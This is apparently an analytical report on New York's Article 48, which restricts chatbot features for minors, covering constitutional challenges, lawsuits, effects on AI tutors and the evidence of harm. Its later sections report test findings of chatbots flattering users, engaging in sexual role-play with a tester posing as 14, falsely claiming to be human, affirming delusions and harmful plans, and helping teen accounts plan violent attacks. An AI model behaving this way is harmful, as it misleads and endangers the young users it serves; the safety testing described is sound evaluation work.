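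An older method suits schoolwork better. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic asked models to comment on a text, varying only whether the user claimed to like it or to have written it. If the feedback is warmer when the user claims to have written the text, the difference measures flattery, and nobody has to judge the text's quality.

These tests counter the claim that sycophancy is too subjective to detect. But they don't settle what clause (d) means, because they measure the rate of sycophancy over many conversations and the clause sets no permitted rate. A regulation could connect the two, for example by treating a company as compliant if its chatbot stays below a set score on an approved test. Without such a regulation, a company whose chatbot has a very low score could still face a complaint about a single sycophantic reply.

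### When is a civil law void for vagueness?

The constitutional rule against vague laws comes from the guarantee of due process. In *Grayned v. City of Rockford* (1972), the Supreme Court said that a law must give a person of ordinary intelligence a reasonable chance to know what it prohibits, and must give officials standards that prevent arbitrary enforcement. A law is not void just because it is hard to apply in some borderline cases.

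In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Court explained how strict the test should be. An Illinois village required a licence to sell items "designed or marketed for use" with illegal drugs, and a shop argued unsuccessfully that it couldn't tell which of its pipes were covered. The Court said it tolerates more vagueness in laws with civil rather than criminal penalties, and in laws aimed at businesses, which can be expected to read the rules and may be able to ask officials to clarify them. It demands more precision when a law threatens to inhibit constitutional rights such as free speech.

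Several of these factors favour New York, because Article 48 is a civil law that regulates businesses, and the attorney general can clarify it. A company whose chatbot tells children "I missed you" would also struggle to challenge clause (c) as vague, because a party whose conduct the law clearly forbids generally can't argue that the law is unclear when applied to others.

Other factors favour a challenger. The penalties are severe for a civil law, particularly if each reply counts as a violation. The law has an actual-knowledge standard for the user's age but none for the forbidden output, so trying in good faith to avoid flattery is no defence. Above all, the clauses restrict words. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2012), the Court set aside civil sanctions against broadcasters because the regulator had not given fair notice that a brief expletive or moment of nudity could be indecent.

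I think a vagueness challenge to Article 48 as a whole would probably fail, and that clauses (d) and (e) are the most vulnerable. If a court struck them down, the rest of the article would still stand.

### Overbreadth, and whether a chatbot's output is speech

The First Amendment doctrine of overbreadth is narrower than Tech:NYC's complaint about useful tools. It lets a challenger defeat a law because of its effect on other people's speech, but only if the law's unconstitutional applications are substantial compared with its legitimate ones. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent back two challenges to social media laws because the lower courts had not made that comparison across the full range of each law's applications. A challenger in New York would have to make it for each clause, comparing the book recommendations and political opinions that minors would lose with the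 manipulative pleas and sexual role-play that the clause would block.

Before that, a court would have to decide whether a chatbot's output counts as protected speech, which the Supreme Court has not done. The best-known ruling against protection, a cautious one, came in May 2025 in a mother's suit against Character Technologies over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots. Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, declined to hold at that early stage that the output was speech, because the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model should qualify. She did allow the company to assert its users' right to receive speech.

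That right may be the stronger argument for a challenger. Nobody at OpenAI chooses the words ChatGPT sends to a particular teenager, so it is hard to call them the company's message. But a teenager who reads an answer about the causes of the First World War is still receiving information, and minors have First Amendment rights too. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to children, holding that a state has no general power to decide which ideas children may encounter.

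If the output is protected, much depends on whether New York is regulating its content. A law that regulates content must normally serve a compelling interest by the least restrictive means (strict scrutiny). New York could answer that it is regulating a deceptive product. A chatbot that tells a customer it missed her is making a false statement to keep her using a commercial service, and misleading commercial speech is not protected. This argument is a good defence of the bans on posing as human and simulating sadness, but a much weaker defence of a ban on answering "which of these two poems do you prefer?"

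### Age checks after *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*

The age rule raises a separate problem because it also burdens adults. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court voted six to three to uphold a Texas law that requires age checks on websites where more than a third of the content is sexual material harmful to minors. The Court applied intermediate scrutiny, an easier test to meet, which requires a law to advance an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. It reasoned that Texas's power to keep such material from children includes the power to require proof of age, and that the burden on adults is incidental.

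The decision helps New York most with clause (l), because sexual content is the subject on which the Court has let states restrict what children see. It helps less with the clauses on flattery, opinions and questions about feelings, because these are not obscene for anyone. If a court treats the output as protected speech, *Brown* is the closer precedent for those clauses.

Article 48 also has no provision for parental consent, so a mother cannot authorise her 17-year-old to use the adult version. New York's law on addictive feeds does let parents consent. A challenger would cite parental consent as an obvious, less restrictive alternative.

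### Lawsuits, federal action and amendments since the signing

Nobody appears to have sued over Article 48 by early December 2026, but NetChoice, a technology trade group, filed two suits against other New York laws in November. One, announced on 13 November in *NetChoice Sues New York* (Foster, 2026), challenges a law that makes social media services display warnings written by the state. That suit is about compelled speech and has little bearing on chatbots.

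The more important case concerns the addictive feeds law, Article 45, which is the source of the chatbot law's approved age checks. On 23 November NetChoice asked a federal court in Manhattan to block its enforcement. According to *NetChoice sues to block New York’s social media feed rules* (2026), the group argues that the state is interfering with how platforms arrange speech and burdening adults' privacy, even though the rules require an option that needs no government identification.

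The Article 45 rules take effect on 25 January, more than three weeks after the chatbot law does. Until then, operators can use the fallback standard in section 1804. A NetChoice victory would probably leave operators on that fallback for longer, but they would still have to check ages. However, if the judge holds that proving their age is too great a burden on adults who want a personalised feed, lawyers for a chatbot company will make the same argument about adults who want a chatbot with a memory.

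A company that wants to stop Article 48 before it takes effect should not wait long to sue. Elon Musk's company xAI challenged a Minnesota ban on AI tools that generate nude images of people, arguing in part that it was overbroad. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* records that xAI sued almost three months after the law was signed and asked for emergency relief three days before it took effect. The judge refused a temporary order because of the delay, and in September also refused a preliminary injunction, mainly because xAI had not acted diligently, without assessing whether it was likely to win. New York's law allows less time, only nine weeks between signing and taking effect, so a judge there might be more forgiving.

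The federal government could also intervene. An executive order President Trump signed in December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws. In April 2026 the department joined xAI's suit against Colorado's AI Act, which covers discrimination by automated systems. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) counts the case as the task force's first win. NetChoice had praised the suit and, in terms close to Tech:NYC's, condemned "vague and amorphous mandates" that chill protected speech. Other parts of the order had stalled by June. The Foundation reported that the Federal Trade Commission was more than two months late with a statement on when federal consumer law overrides state AI laws.

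The order contains a limited exception for child safety. It told officials to draft a law for Congress that would override state AI laws but leave otherwise lawful child-safety protections alone. The exception does not restrict the task force, which could still sue New York. An executive order cannot by itself cancel a state law, so until Congress acts, the department would have to persuade a judge that Article 48 conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal statute.

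Congress has not acted. A bipartisan House draft, described in Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, would bar states for three years from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". Article 48 regulates what operators offer to users, so the ban probably wouldn't cover it, although a company might argue that it can only remove flattery by retraining its model. Another package, the KIDS Act, would also regulate chatbots, including by banning them from claiming to be licensed professionals, but Tech Policy Press' *States Step In Where Congress Stalls on AI Safeguards for Kids* found no concrete federal progress.

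Lawmakers in Albany could fix the wording sooner than any of these by passing a short "chapter amendment" early in the next session. The approval memo may record an agreement to do so, but no text of an amendment to Article 48 appears to be public. Two or three lines would be enough to restore the January wording on flattery and allow a chatbot to ask a distressed child whether she is all right.

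## Could the law cut children off from AI learning tools?

Some children could lose a learning tool because of the law, but many more would probably keep a plainer version of it. Section 1801 bars operators from providing unsafe features to minors but lets them provide the rest of the chatbot. A 14-year-old in Buffalo would therefore lose her AI tutor only if it could not work without one of those features, or if the company decided that serving minors in New York was not worth the risk.

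The bill's own supporters made this point unclear. The New York State Senate headline *AI Chatbot Ban for Minors Passes Internet & Technology Committee* (2026) suggests that children would lose chatbots altogether. Gonzalez's announcement of the bill, *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill to Protect Minors from AI Chatbots* (New York State Senate), more accurately describes a ban on serving minors "when the technology contains certain unsafe features."

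### Which learning tools does the law cover?

The Business Council's *AI Chatbot Features Unsafe for Minors* (2026) lists learning products that the employers' group expected the bill to reach, including homework and tutoring tools in schools and libraries, reading and language apps, accessibility software, coding assistants and AI research assistants. The list is mostly right, because the definition of a covered AI companion depends on how a product works, whatever its subject. But some educational software falls outside that definition, such as a program that picks the next question from a fixed bank, because it generates nothing new, or a spellchecker, because it doesn't hold a conversation.

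| Tool | Does the law cover it? | Would an exemption help? |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose assistant, such as ChatGPT or Gemini, used for homework | Very probably | No, because it answers on almost any topic |
| AI tutor for several school subjects | Yes | Doubtful, since the exemptions do not mention teaching |
| Language app with a spoken conversation partner | Yes | Doubtful, since practice conversations wander over every topic |
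| Coding assistant that answers only programming questions | Yes | Probably, as technical assistance |
| Chatbot that only finds and summarises sources for school projects | Yes | Probably, as research assistance |
| Quiz program with a fixed bank of questions | No | Not needed |

The law's effect in schools also depends on who counts as the operator. The Council gave the example of a school district that deploys an AI reading assistant. Under the signed text, the district is probably not an operator, because the definition covers only people, associations and businesses. But the company that supplies the assistant probably is one, so pupils would still get the restricted version.

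### Why the research exemption helps few tutors

The New York State Senate added the exemption for "efficiency improvements or research or technical assistance" on 1 June, three days before it passed the bill. Section 1801 does not apply to an exempt tool, so the tool could praise pupils lavishly, remember their health problems and skip the age check. The exemption would therefore be valuable to a tutoring company.

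Teaching probably does not qualify. Finding sources for an essay on the Erie Canal is research assistance, and fixing a pupil's computer program is technical assistance, but explaining why a half and a third make five sixths is neither in ordinary English. A company might call it an efficiency improvement, but that phrase better describes a chatbot that does a pupil's homework than one that makes her work through it.

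Even if a court read those words generously, the tool would have to be "unable to respond" on topics outside its purpose. *New York's AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that an open-ended tutor does not become exempt merely because a student uses it for homework. A tutor built only for maths has a better claim, but it still runs on a language model. Developers train and instruct such models to decline other subjects, but determined teenagers get around the refusals. If one pupil gets the tutor to discuss her break-up, it was able to respond. A sensible regulator would ask whether the company had built and tested the refusal properly, but section 1801 makes no allowance for that.

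The condition can also conflict with safety. If a pupil types that she wants to die and a maths tutoring chatbot gives her the number of a crisis line, it has responded on a topic other than maths. The attorney general seems very unlikely to sue over that, but a company that wanted certainty could have a separate filter display the number instead of the chatbot.

Article 47, the earlier law on companions, restricts learning tools much less. According to Manatt's summary, it covers only systems that, among other things, ask about the user's emotions unprompted, and it expressly excludes productivity tools. A maths tutor that never asks about feelings would probably not be covered.

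### A maths tutor on three evenings

Suppose a 14-year-old uses an AI maths tutor at seven o'clock on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, starting a new session each time. No exemption applies.

On Monday she types that she has dyslexia and asks for short sentences. She then adds 1/2 and 1/3 and gets 2/5 by adding the tops and the bottoms separately. The tutor rewrites the fractions as 3/6 and 2/6 and shows her that they add up to 5/6. It may keep its sentences short all evening because she mentioned the dyslexia in this session and less than twelve hours ago.

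An AI tutor could break the law by how it describes itself. Clause (b) bans output "stating or implying" that the chatbot has a personal or professional relationship with the user, or "an authority figure role". A chatbot that opens with "Hi, I'm your maths tutor" arguably claims a professional relationship, since people tutor for pay. The New York State Senate's first print of the bill, in January, gave examples of forbidden roles, including "coach or counselor". The next print made the wording more awkward for tutors. It dropped the examples and added the authority figure, a phrase that most people would apply to a teacher.

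A company could reply that "professional" refers to licensed professions such as medicine and law. But the drafters wrote "licensed professionals" in clause (j) and not in clause (b), so they evidently knew how to limit a clause to people with licences when they wanted to.

A better argument for the company is that teaching somebody fractions does not imply a relationship any more than a textbook does. On that reading, the tutor may explain, set exercises and mark answers, as long as it does not present itself as her teacher. It could lawfully say "Question 3 is wrong, so try a common denominator", but not "As your tutor, I expect you to finish this tonight".

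This is probably how a court would read the clause, and it requires little more than a change of wording. The pupil would lose some of the pressure a human tutor can apply, because children have less reason to mind disappointing a program than disappointing a teacher. The tool could restore some of that pressure by passing on a real teacher's instructions, such as "Ms Ortiz set five questions for Thursday."

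There is also a case for making AI tutors sound more impersonal. NYSUT, the state teachers' union, argued in *Tell our lawmakers to pass S.9051/A.10379-A and protect minors* that young people may experience chatbots as "trusted companions or mentors", and that this perceived intimacy is the danger.

On Tuesday she starts a new session, so clause (f) bars the tutor from using what she said on Monday about her "mental or physical health or well-being, or matters personal to the user". Dyslexia very likely counts as health information, because it is a learning disability that psychiatrists classify as a neurodevelopmental disorder. If it doesn't, it is surely a personal matter. The tutor must go back to its usual sentences until she mentions the dyslexia again.

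It is harder to say whether her trouble with fractions falls under "matters personal to the user." A broad reading could include any fact about her, even a wrong answer, and the tutor would have to start each evening without any information about her from earlier sessions. The narrow reading, which covers only private matters similar to health and well-being, is more convincing. Courts often interpret a general phrase in light of the specific words beside it, and if every fact about a user were a personal matter, the drafters would not have needed to mention health.

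On the narrow reading, the tutor may start the student's Tuesday session with more fractions. It can keep a record of what she gets wrong, but not of one of the reasons she gets it wrong.

What the tutor can use also depends on how she words things. A log showing that she answered 2/5 is a record of schoolwork. If she had written "I'm hopeless at fractions and my dad has given up on me", the log would show the same weakness, but also details about her family and her opinion of herself. The tutor could still set fractions the next day because of her wrong answers, but it could not bring up her father.

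Suppose that on Tuesday she also mentions that she gets 25% extra time in exams, and that she panicked in the last one. On Wednesday, the night before a test, she asks for a practice paper under exam conditions. The standard time is 40 minutes and she would get 50, but the tutor must set the clock to 40 unless she mentions her extra time again. It also may not use her earlier panic as a reason to suggest starting with an easy question, although it could give that advice to every pupil.

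### What could a company redesign?

Clause (f) covers only information "acquired from the user". If a parent or teacher uses a separate page to record that a child has dyslexia and needs extra time, the AI tutor has not acquired that information from the child. The clause would then seem to permit the tutor to use it in later sessions.

A company could also store a neutral preference. A switch marked "short sentences" records how a child likes to read, while one marked "dyslexia" records something close to a diagnosis. The child could keep a line about herself on her own device and paste it in at the start of each session, so that the tutor receives it anew. If the company automated the pasting, the attorney general might well call it evasion.

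None of these changes would fully replace the tutor's memory. Parents and teachers can enter only what they know, and a child may tell a tutor about her panic before she tells them. The tutor would also no longer be able to connect signs that appear weeks apart, such as a run of careless mistakes and a comment in September that she sleeps badly before tests.

Outside schoolwork, the loss can be more serious. Brinsa reports an example from the Future of Privacy Forum in which a child mentions a peanut allergy and returns the next day to ask about a candy bar containing peanuts. Clause (f) may bar the chatbot from using the earlier remark to warn her. The chatbot could still tell everyone who asks about the bar that it contains peanuts, because that doesn't use anyone's history. A careful company would include such general warnings, but they work only for dangers it can foresee.

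There is a serious reason to limit memory. *Civil Society Support for Youth AI Privacy Act Senate Commerce Letter* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC and its allies, supports a federal bill that would stop companies from building an open-ended memory of a child's past conversations, so that chatbots could not keep drawing on the child's fears and insecurities. LaCasse reports that Hochul went further at the signing, saying that chatbots could no longer "keep sensitive information" about a minor's health. Her description is wrong, because clause (f) restricts how information is used, not whether it is stored. A record of wrong answers in maths has little to do with either concern, which is another reason to prefer the narrow reading.

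The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, would leave more of this to parents. It argued in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) that a feature harmful to one child may be valuable to another, so parents should have simple tools to adjust a chatbot to their child's needs. For example, most parents would let a tutor remember that their child has dyslexia. A parental switch gives weaker protection to children whose parents never open the settings, but New York could have allowed one for clause (f) alone.

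### Tools that depend on a banned feature

The maths tutor survives because nothing central to teaching maths is on the list. Some other tools are less fortunate.

A language-learning app might play a Parisian waiter so that a pupil can order lunch in French. Clause (a) bans output suggesting that the chatbot is a "real or fictional individual or character" who is human, which probably rules out the waiter, as well as a history app that lets a class question Abraham Lincoln. A company might argue that a label reading "this is a simulation" prevents any such suggestion, but the clause expressly includes fictional characters, whom nobody mistakes for real people. The history app could instead describe what Lincoln argued, and the language app could write both halves of the restaurant scene for the pupil to read aloud. But the language pupil would then lose the practice of answering someone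 on the spot, which is the main point of the exercise.

Software for practising social skills is an even harder case. An autistic teenager might use a chatbot to rehearse how to respond when a classmate is upset, which only works if the chatbot plays a person with feelings.

The trade group CCIA told Hochul in *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors (Veto Request)* (2026) that the bill would "effectively eliminate" AI tutoring with adaptive personalisation, creative writing, and special education tools that motivate pupils through emotional engagement. Special education is its strongest example, because such tools may rely on both information about a child's disability and an emotional tone.

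CCIA overstated the other two restrictions. An AI tutor may adapt to each answer during a session, and on the narrow reading of clause (f), it may also keep the pupil's academic record for the next session. A chatbot can still write a sad poem or a murderer's lines in a pupil's play, because clause (a) concerns what the output suggests about the chatbot itself.

### Did the amendments meet the education objections?

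The Business Council's 9 May memo was about the New York State Assembly's *A. 10379--A* (2026), which still had the January wording on unsafe features. Later versions of the bill met several of the Council's objections, including its objection to private lawsuits, which it had said would expose small education companies and nonprofits to unpredictable costs.

The objections closest to teaching were less successful. The Council gave the example of a tutor that says "I think you did a great job on that answer." That sentence is still risky under the signed text because it states an opinion and, if the answer was mediocre, could count as flattery. The legislature also left the twelve-hour clause unchanged, although the Council had called the limit arbitrary and warned that it would impair accessibility features, as it does for the girl with dyslexia.

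The Business Council also complained that the bill had no exemption for educational technology, unlike "comparable state and federal frameworks". It did not name those frameworks in that passage. The exemption for research and technical assistance at best partly addressed this complaint.

The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), a trade group whose members include education software companies, wrote in March, when the January wording was still in place. That wording treated posing as a "coach or counselor" as an unsafe feature, which came close to covering tutoring. The phrase has since been removed, but the ban on authority figures added at the same time is at least as much of a problem for AI tutors.

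Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* justified covering homework assistants by arguing that pupils drift from schoolwork to personal topics. This is a good argument against exempting ChatGPT whenever a pupil uses it for homework, but a weak one against exempting a tutor that can discuss only chemistry, because pupils can't drift to personal topics with it.

The legislature could therefore add "instruction in a school subject" to the research exemption, keep the condition about other topics, and lose little of the protection that Common Sense Media wanted. It would be wise to lift only the clauses that interfere with teaching, such as those on opinions and memory. The present exemptions lift all twelve clauses, including the bans on promoting self-harm and on sexual content, which a tutor doesn't need lifted. The attorney general might achieve part of this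 by issuing a rule that research assistance includes explaining a school subject, though a court could find that the rule reads the exemption too broadly.

The sponsors have answered the critics in more general terms. Gonzalez said at the signing that the law puts "real guardrails on how chatbots talk to children", which implies that children will keep talking to them. Common Sense Media's fact sheet addressed access more directly, listing orders requiring a developer to "modify or restrict access to their product" among the possible results of enforcement. The bill's backers therefore foresaw that some children might lose a chatbot, at least when its maker had broken the law.

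### An age limit of 13, and the move to unregulated services

CCIA asked Hochul to limit the law to children under 13, the cutoff in the federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, which restricts the collection of young children's data. It argued that a 16-year-old researching a school project needs a wider range of material than a 7-year-old playing video games.

That is true, but most of the twelve clauses govern how a chatbot behaves towards a child and leave her free to ask about almost any topic. She can study the Holocaust or the opioid crisis with a chatbot that never claims to be her friend. The clauses on dangerous content are more likely to restrict her research, for example if she needs frank information about sex for a health class.

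Limiting the law to children under 13, as proposed, would also remove most of its effect. OpenAI's terms require ChatGPT users to be at least 13, so the law would mainly protect children who aren't allowed to use the chatbot. Adam Raine, whose parents supported the law, was 16 when he died.

CCIA's point about age is stronger as a case for setting different rules for different ages. Article 48 restricts chatbots in the same way for a 17-year-old applying to university as for a 7-year-old. The legislature could have let 16- and 17-year-olds turn on memory for schoolwork while still banning sexual content and simulated romance for everyone under 18.

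The trade group also warned that the law could push minors towards foreign AI companions or an underground market. Article 48 applies to operators outside the state if their users are in New York, but a small company abroad may ignore an American court. Children can also avoid operators altogether by running a model privately on their own computers, which, as Popular AI notes, the law does not expressly ban.

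*Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (Lang and colleagues, 2025) found some evidence of this kind of shift in American states that required age checks on pornography sites. Searches for the largest site that complied fell by about half, while searches for a large site that did not comply rose by nearly half. The study could not separate minors from adults, and it measured searches rather than visits, but users were plainly looking for a site without the check.

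Whether pupils would do the same depends on what they want from a chatbot. A teenager who misses a simulated boyfriend has a strong reason to look for another one, but a pupil who wants help with simultaneous equations has hardly any reason to leave a restricted tutor that still solves them. If companies shut minors out altogether, though, that pupil would have to go elsewhere, and the services that still admitted her might be the least careful ones.

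### What can companies do?

A company with a general-purpose chatbot has four main choices.

| Choice | What a 14-year-old gets | What an adult must do |
|---|---|---|
| Check ages, and give minors and unchecked users a restricted version | The restricted version | Prove her age to get the full version |
| Remove the twelve features for everyone in New York | The restricted version | Probably nothing, but she loses the features too |
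| Exclude minors | Nothing | Prove her age to get in |
| Leave New York | Nothing | Nothing, because she has no access either |

A company that excludes minors must still establish that everyone else is an adult before offering them the full product, and having users tick a box is not enough. The company does avoid the cost of building a restricted version and the risk that this version sometimes fails to comply. That risk could be substantial, because a company can instruct its model never to flatter a child but cannot guarantee the result over millions of replies. It also does not know whether a court would count each failure as a separate violation.

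Makers of dedicated tutoring tools cannot shut out children and keep their business in New York, because children are their market. A company that sells a reading tutor to middle schools will either build the restricted version or leave the state. Makers of general-purpose assistants are the most likely to keep adults and shut out children, because teenagers are a small share of their users and perhaps a large share of their legal risk.

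Companies have already tried several of these approaches elsewhere. In October 2025 Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November. Until then it limited them to two hours a day, and it kept other features open to them, such as making videos and stories. Its decision is a poor guide to what Google would do with a homework helper, because Character.AI's main product was the simulated relationship and a restricted version would have had little to offer.

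OpenAI chose a restricted version. In September 2025 it gave parents controls that include switching off ChatGPT's memory. In January 2026 it began to estimate users' ages from their accounts and behaviour, and to give the teenage version to anyone it could not confidently identify as an adult. Adults given that version by mistake can prove their age. This is close to what New York requires for users whose age has not been checked, although the state may not accept OpenAI's estimates as good enough. OpenAI would also have to change the teenage version itself, because clause (f) bars much of the memory that parents can now leave on.

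Meta took a middle course in January 2026, when it said it would pause teenagers' access to its AI characters but leave its general assistant available to them.

Leaving New York may be the cheapest choice for a small company. The social network Bluesky blocked users in Mississippi in August 2025 because a state law would have required it to check everyone's age, which it said its small team could not manage. A start-up with a few thousand pupils in New York could easily do the same, particularly with nine weeks to prepare.

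As of early December, no major chatbot company appears to have announced what it will do in New York. The precedents suggest that the large ones will keep their general assistants open to teenagers but remove some features. They have already built versions for teenagers, and they would lose future customers by turning teenagers away.

### What would a pupil lose?

How much children would lose without an AI tutor depends on how much they learn from it. The Business Council warned that New York's children would fall behind their peers "nationally and internationally", but neither its memo nor CCIA's veto request cites a study of how much children learn from an AI tutor.

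A trial that gave some pupils a tutor with the features New York forbids, and others the same tutor without them, would settle most of this dispute. Pupils might open a tutor more often if it is warm and remembers them, in which case the restrictions would hurt. But where a teacher leads the work, it may matter less whether the tutor is charming or presents itself as an authority.

A pupil would lose far more by being shut out of an AI tutor than by using one redesigned with fewer features. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a tutor with every feature would raise a pupil's maths mark by ten points over a year, and a restricted one would raise it by nine. The pupil would lose one point of improvement with the restricted tutor and all ten with no tutor.

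The Council argued that children from poorer families, who use AI in place of private tutoring, would lose the most. That is plausible if companies withdraw their tools, since richer families can hire a tutor instead.

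## How strong is the evidence of harm that Common Sense Media relies on?

If the banned features are "dangerous, and even deadly", as Steyer says, banning them is worth it even if AI tutors become plainer. The evidence of harm is good for a few of the features. Researchers posing as teenagers have repeatedly gotten chatbots to engage in sexual role-play and give harmful advice. The evidence that friendliness, flattery or memory harms children is much weaker, partly because most experiments on those features used adults.

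### What the survey of teenagers measured

Hochul's office quoted the finding that 72% of teenagers have used an AI companion, which comes from Robb and Mann's *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025), a Common Sense Media report. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, surveyed 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 between 30 April and 14 May 2025. It found that 52% used companions at least a few times a month and 13% used them daily. The margin of error was 4.2 percentage points.

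The survey described companions as "like digital friends or characters" and gave Character.AI and Replika as examples. Teenagers were told to leave out homework helpers, but to count ChatGPT or Claude if they used it as a companion. Some probably counted ordinary ChatGPT use too. Robb and Mann list this among the survey's limitations, and Robb told Education Week (2025) that the high figure made him wonder about it himself. The confusion matters more for the idea that three-quarters of teenagers have had a digital friend than for the law's scope, since the law covers ChatGPT anyway.

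The survey answers suggest that most respondents haven't used AI companions socially. Asked how they used or saw companions, 46% of all respondents chose "a tool or program" and 33% chose at least one social use. Social uses included practising conversation (18%), seeking emotional or mental health support (12%), treating the companion as a friend (9%) and romance or flirting (8%). Among those who had used companions, 80% spent more time with real friends than with the AI, 6% spent more time with the AI, and 39% had used social skills in real life that they had practised with a companion.

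Common Sense Media's publicity was more alarming than these answers. In *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025), which the group released with the survey, Steyer described "a generation that's replacing human connection with machines". The New York fact sheet also wrongly states that one-third of teenagers felt uncomfortable with a chatbot's behaviour. The survey's figure was 34% of companion users, or about a quarter of all teenagers. Most of the users who had felt uncomfortable said it had happened only once or twice.

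### Why use is not harm

Reporters often cite a study by RAND, a nonprofit research organisation, alongside the survey. In November 2025, RAND surveyed 1,009 people aged 12 to 21, and 19.2% said they had used a chatbot for advice or help when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed. The figure was 13.1% a year earlier, according to RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026). Of those who had sought such advice, 63% had told nobody.

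The 19.2% includes adults, whom the law does not protect. Young adults used chatbots this way more often than younger teenagers did, so the share among minors must be lower.

Neither survey measured whether anyone was worse off. A girl who asks ChatGPT at midnight how to stop a panic attack counts as a user whether it teaches her to slow her breathing or advises her to avoid school for a month. The harm also depends on what she would have done otherwise. The chatbot may have left her worse off if she would have woken her mother, but it may have helped if she would have lain awake alone.

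In RAND's survey, 92% of respondents called the advice somewhat or very helpful. The researchers warn that this may reflect the chatbots' flattery more than the quality of their advice, so it is weak evidence of benefit too. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026), the journal article on the same survey, reports that young people who had recently talked to a doctor about their mental health were more likely to use chatbots for advice. At least some of them, then, had help from someone other than the chatbot.

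### What happens when testers pose as teenagers

Common Sense Media's risk tests come closer to showing harm, because they record what chatbots tell children. In April 2025 its staff tested Character.AI with advice from psychiatrists at Stanford's Brainstorm Lab. Characters refused many prompts from teenage accounts, but Common Sense Media's *Character.AI* (2025) describes a voice conversation in which a character engaged in sexual behaviour with a user whose stated age was 14. Characters also claimed to be real people despite the app's disclaimers. The assessment says companions might help a shy teenager practise a difficult conversation. It says they might also ease loneliness, but calls the evidence for that shaky.

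Character.AI has since ended open-ended chat for minors, so the test is better evidence of what an unregulated companion app can do than of what Character.AI does today.

*Teens Should Steer Clear of Using AI Chatbots for Mental Health* (Klein, 2025) reports that the group's researchers then spent four months testing the general-purpose chatbots ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI. They posed as teenagers with 13 different mental health conditions, using both single questions and long conversations in which symptoms emerged slowly. Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025) reports that all four usually responded well to explicit mentions of suicide in short exchanges but did worse as conversations went on. Gemini congratulated a tester simulating psychosis who said she had built a tool for seeing the future. Meta AI raised the possibility of an eating disorder with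 a tester who described vomiting after meals, but dropped it when the tester blamed an upset stomach.

These failures are serious, but not all of them support the case for the law. The group's main complaint was that chatbots missed warning signs spread across several messages. Clause (f) would make this problem worse, because it would bar a chatbot from connecting a girl's remark on Monday that she throws up after meals with her remark on Thursday that she feels faint.

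The group also praised a reply that New York would probably forbid. A tester described getting a large tattoo on impulse and wanting to leave school at once. Claude wrote "I'm genuinely worried about you right now" and urged the tester to see a counsellor. Claiming to be worried suggests a human emotion, which clause (a) bans, and is arguably an emotional appeal under clause (c). Claude could have given the same advice without that claim, but nobody in this test compared a warm warning with a neutral one.

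The newest test covers ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI launched on 18 August 2026. Testers sent more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the launch and half after. Psychiatrists had decided in advance which prompts called for a crisis line or another referral. After the launch, ChatGPT failed to make more than one in four of those referrals, according to Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens*. It refused explicit sexual role-play but still talked like a friend to teenagers who treated it like a person.

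Testers also talked openly about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, for up to an hour each, and no parent's account received an alert. OpenAI replied that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work. Common Sense Media found that some of its accounts had been linked for less time and others for longer, so the requirement explains only some of the missing alerts.

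Article 48 would not fix either problem. It bans output that promotes or facilitates suicide, but it does not require chatbots to mention a crisis line or alert parents. Article 47 requires referring users to crisis services, though it may not cover ChatGPT.

### How far to trust the tests

Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT "High Risk" in October 2025 and "Unacceptable" a year later. Under the method in its *How we conduct AI risk assessments*, a product with a severe potential harm rates as unacceptable even if the harm is infrequent, so the second label doesn't mean that ChatGPT usually harms children. That is a defensible way to treat a risk of death, but readers should look at the failure rates before the label.

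The 2026 test also cannot separate the effect of the teenage version from changes to the underlying model over the same weeks, and the group did not calculate how often its raters agreed. None of these tests tracked what happened to real teenagers. The testers' sponsor campaigned for the law and takes some funding from AI companies, so results from other researchers would be useful.

Other researchers have found similar failures. In a study published in 2025, psychiatrist Andrew Clark posed as a troubled teenager with ten therapy and companion chatbots and proposed six bad ideas to each. The chatbots endorsed the idea in 19 of 60 cases, and nine of the ten supported a depressed girl's wish to stay in her room for a month. In August 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which campaigns against online harm, tested ChatGPT with prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs, and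 judged 53% of 1,200 responses harmful. That was a month before OpenAI introduced parental controls. Lyonne Zhu's *Testing OpenAI Parental Controls*, from the Family Online Safety Institute, used a simulated teenage account and found that the controls were enforced late and risky content still got through.

Companion apps seem to do worse than general-purpose assistants. Ryan Brewster and colleagues (2025) gave 25 chatbots simulated health emergencies involving adolescents, and the general-purpose assistants responded appropriately more often.

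In March 2026 the same Center and CNN tested ten chatbots with accounts for 13-year-olds, and eight of them helped plan violent attacks, according to International Business Times UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests*. This result has little to do with the signed law, but it would have been good evidence for the ban on facilitating physical harm to others, which the legislature dropped.

### Do chatbots make people lonely or dependent?

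Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) surveyed 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 in March. Among those who used AI every day, 42% said it would be hard to go without it for a month. Of these daily users, 54% felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of children who used AI less than once a month or never.

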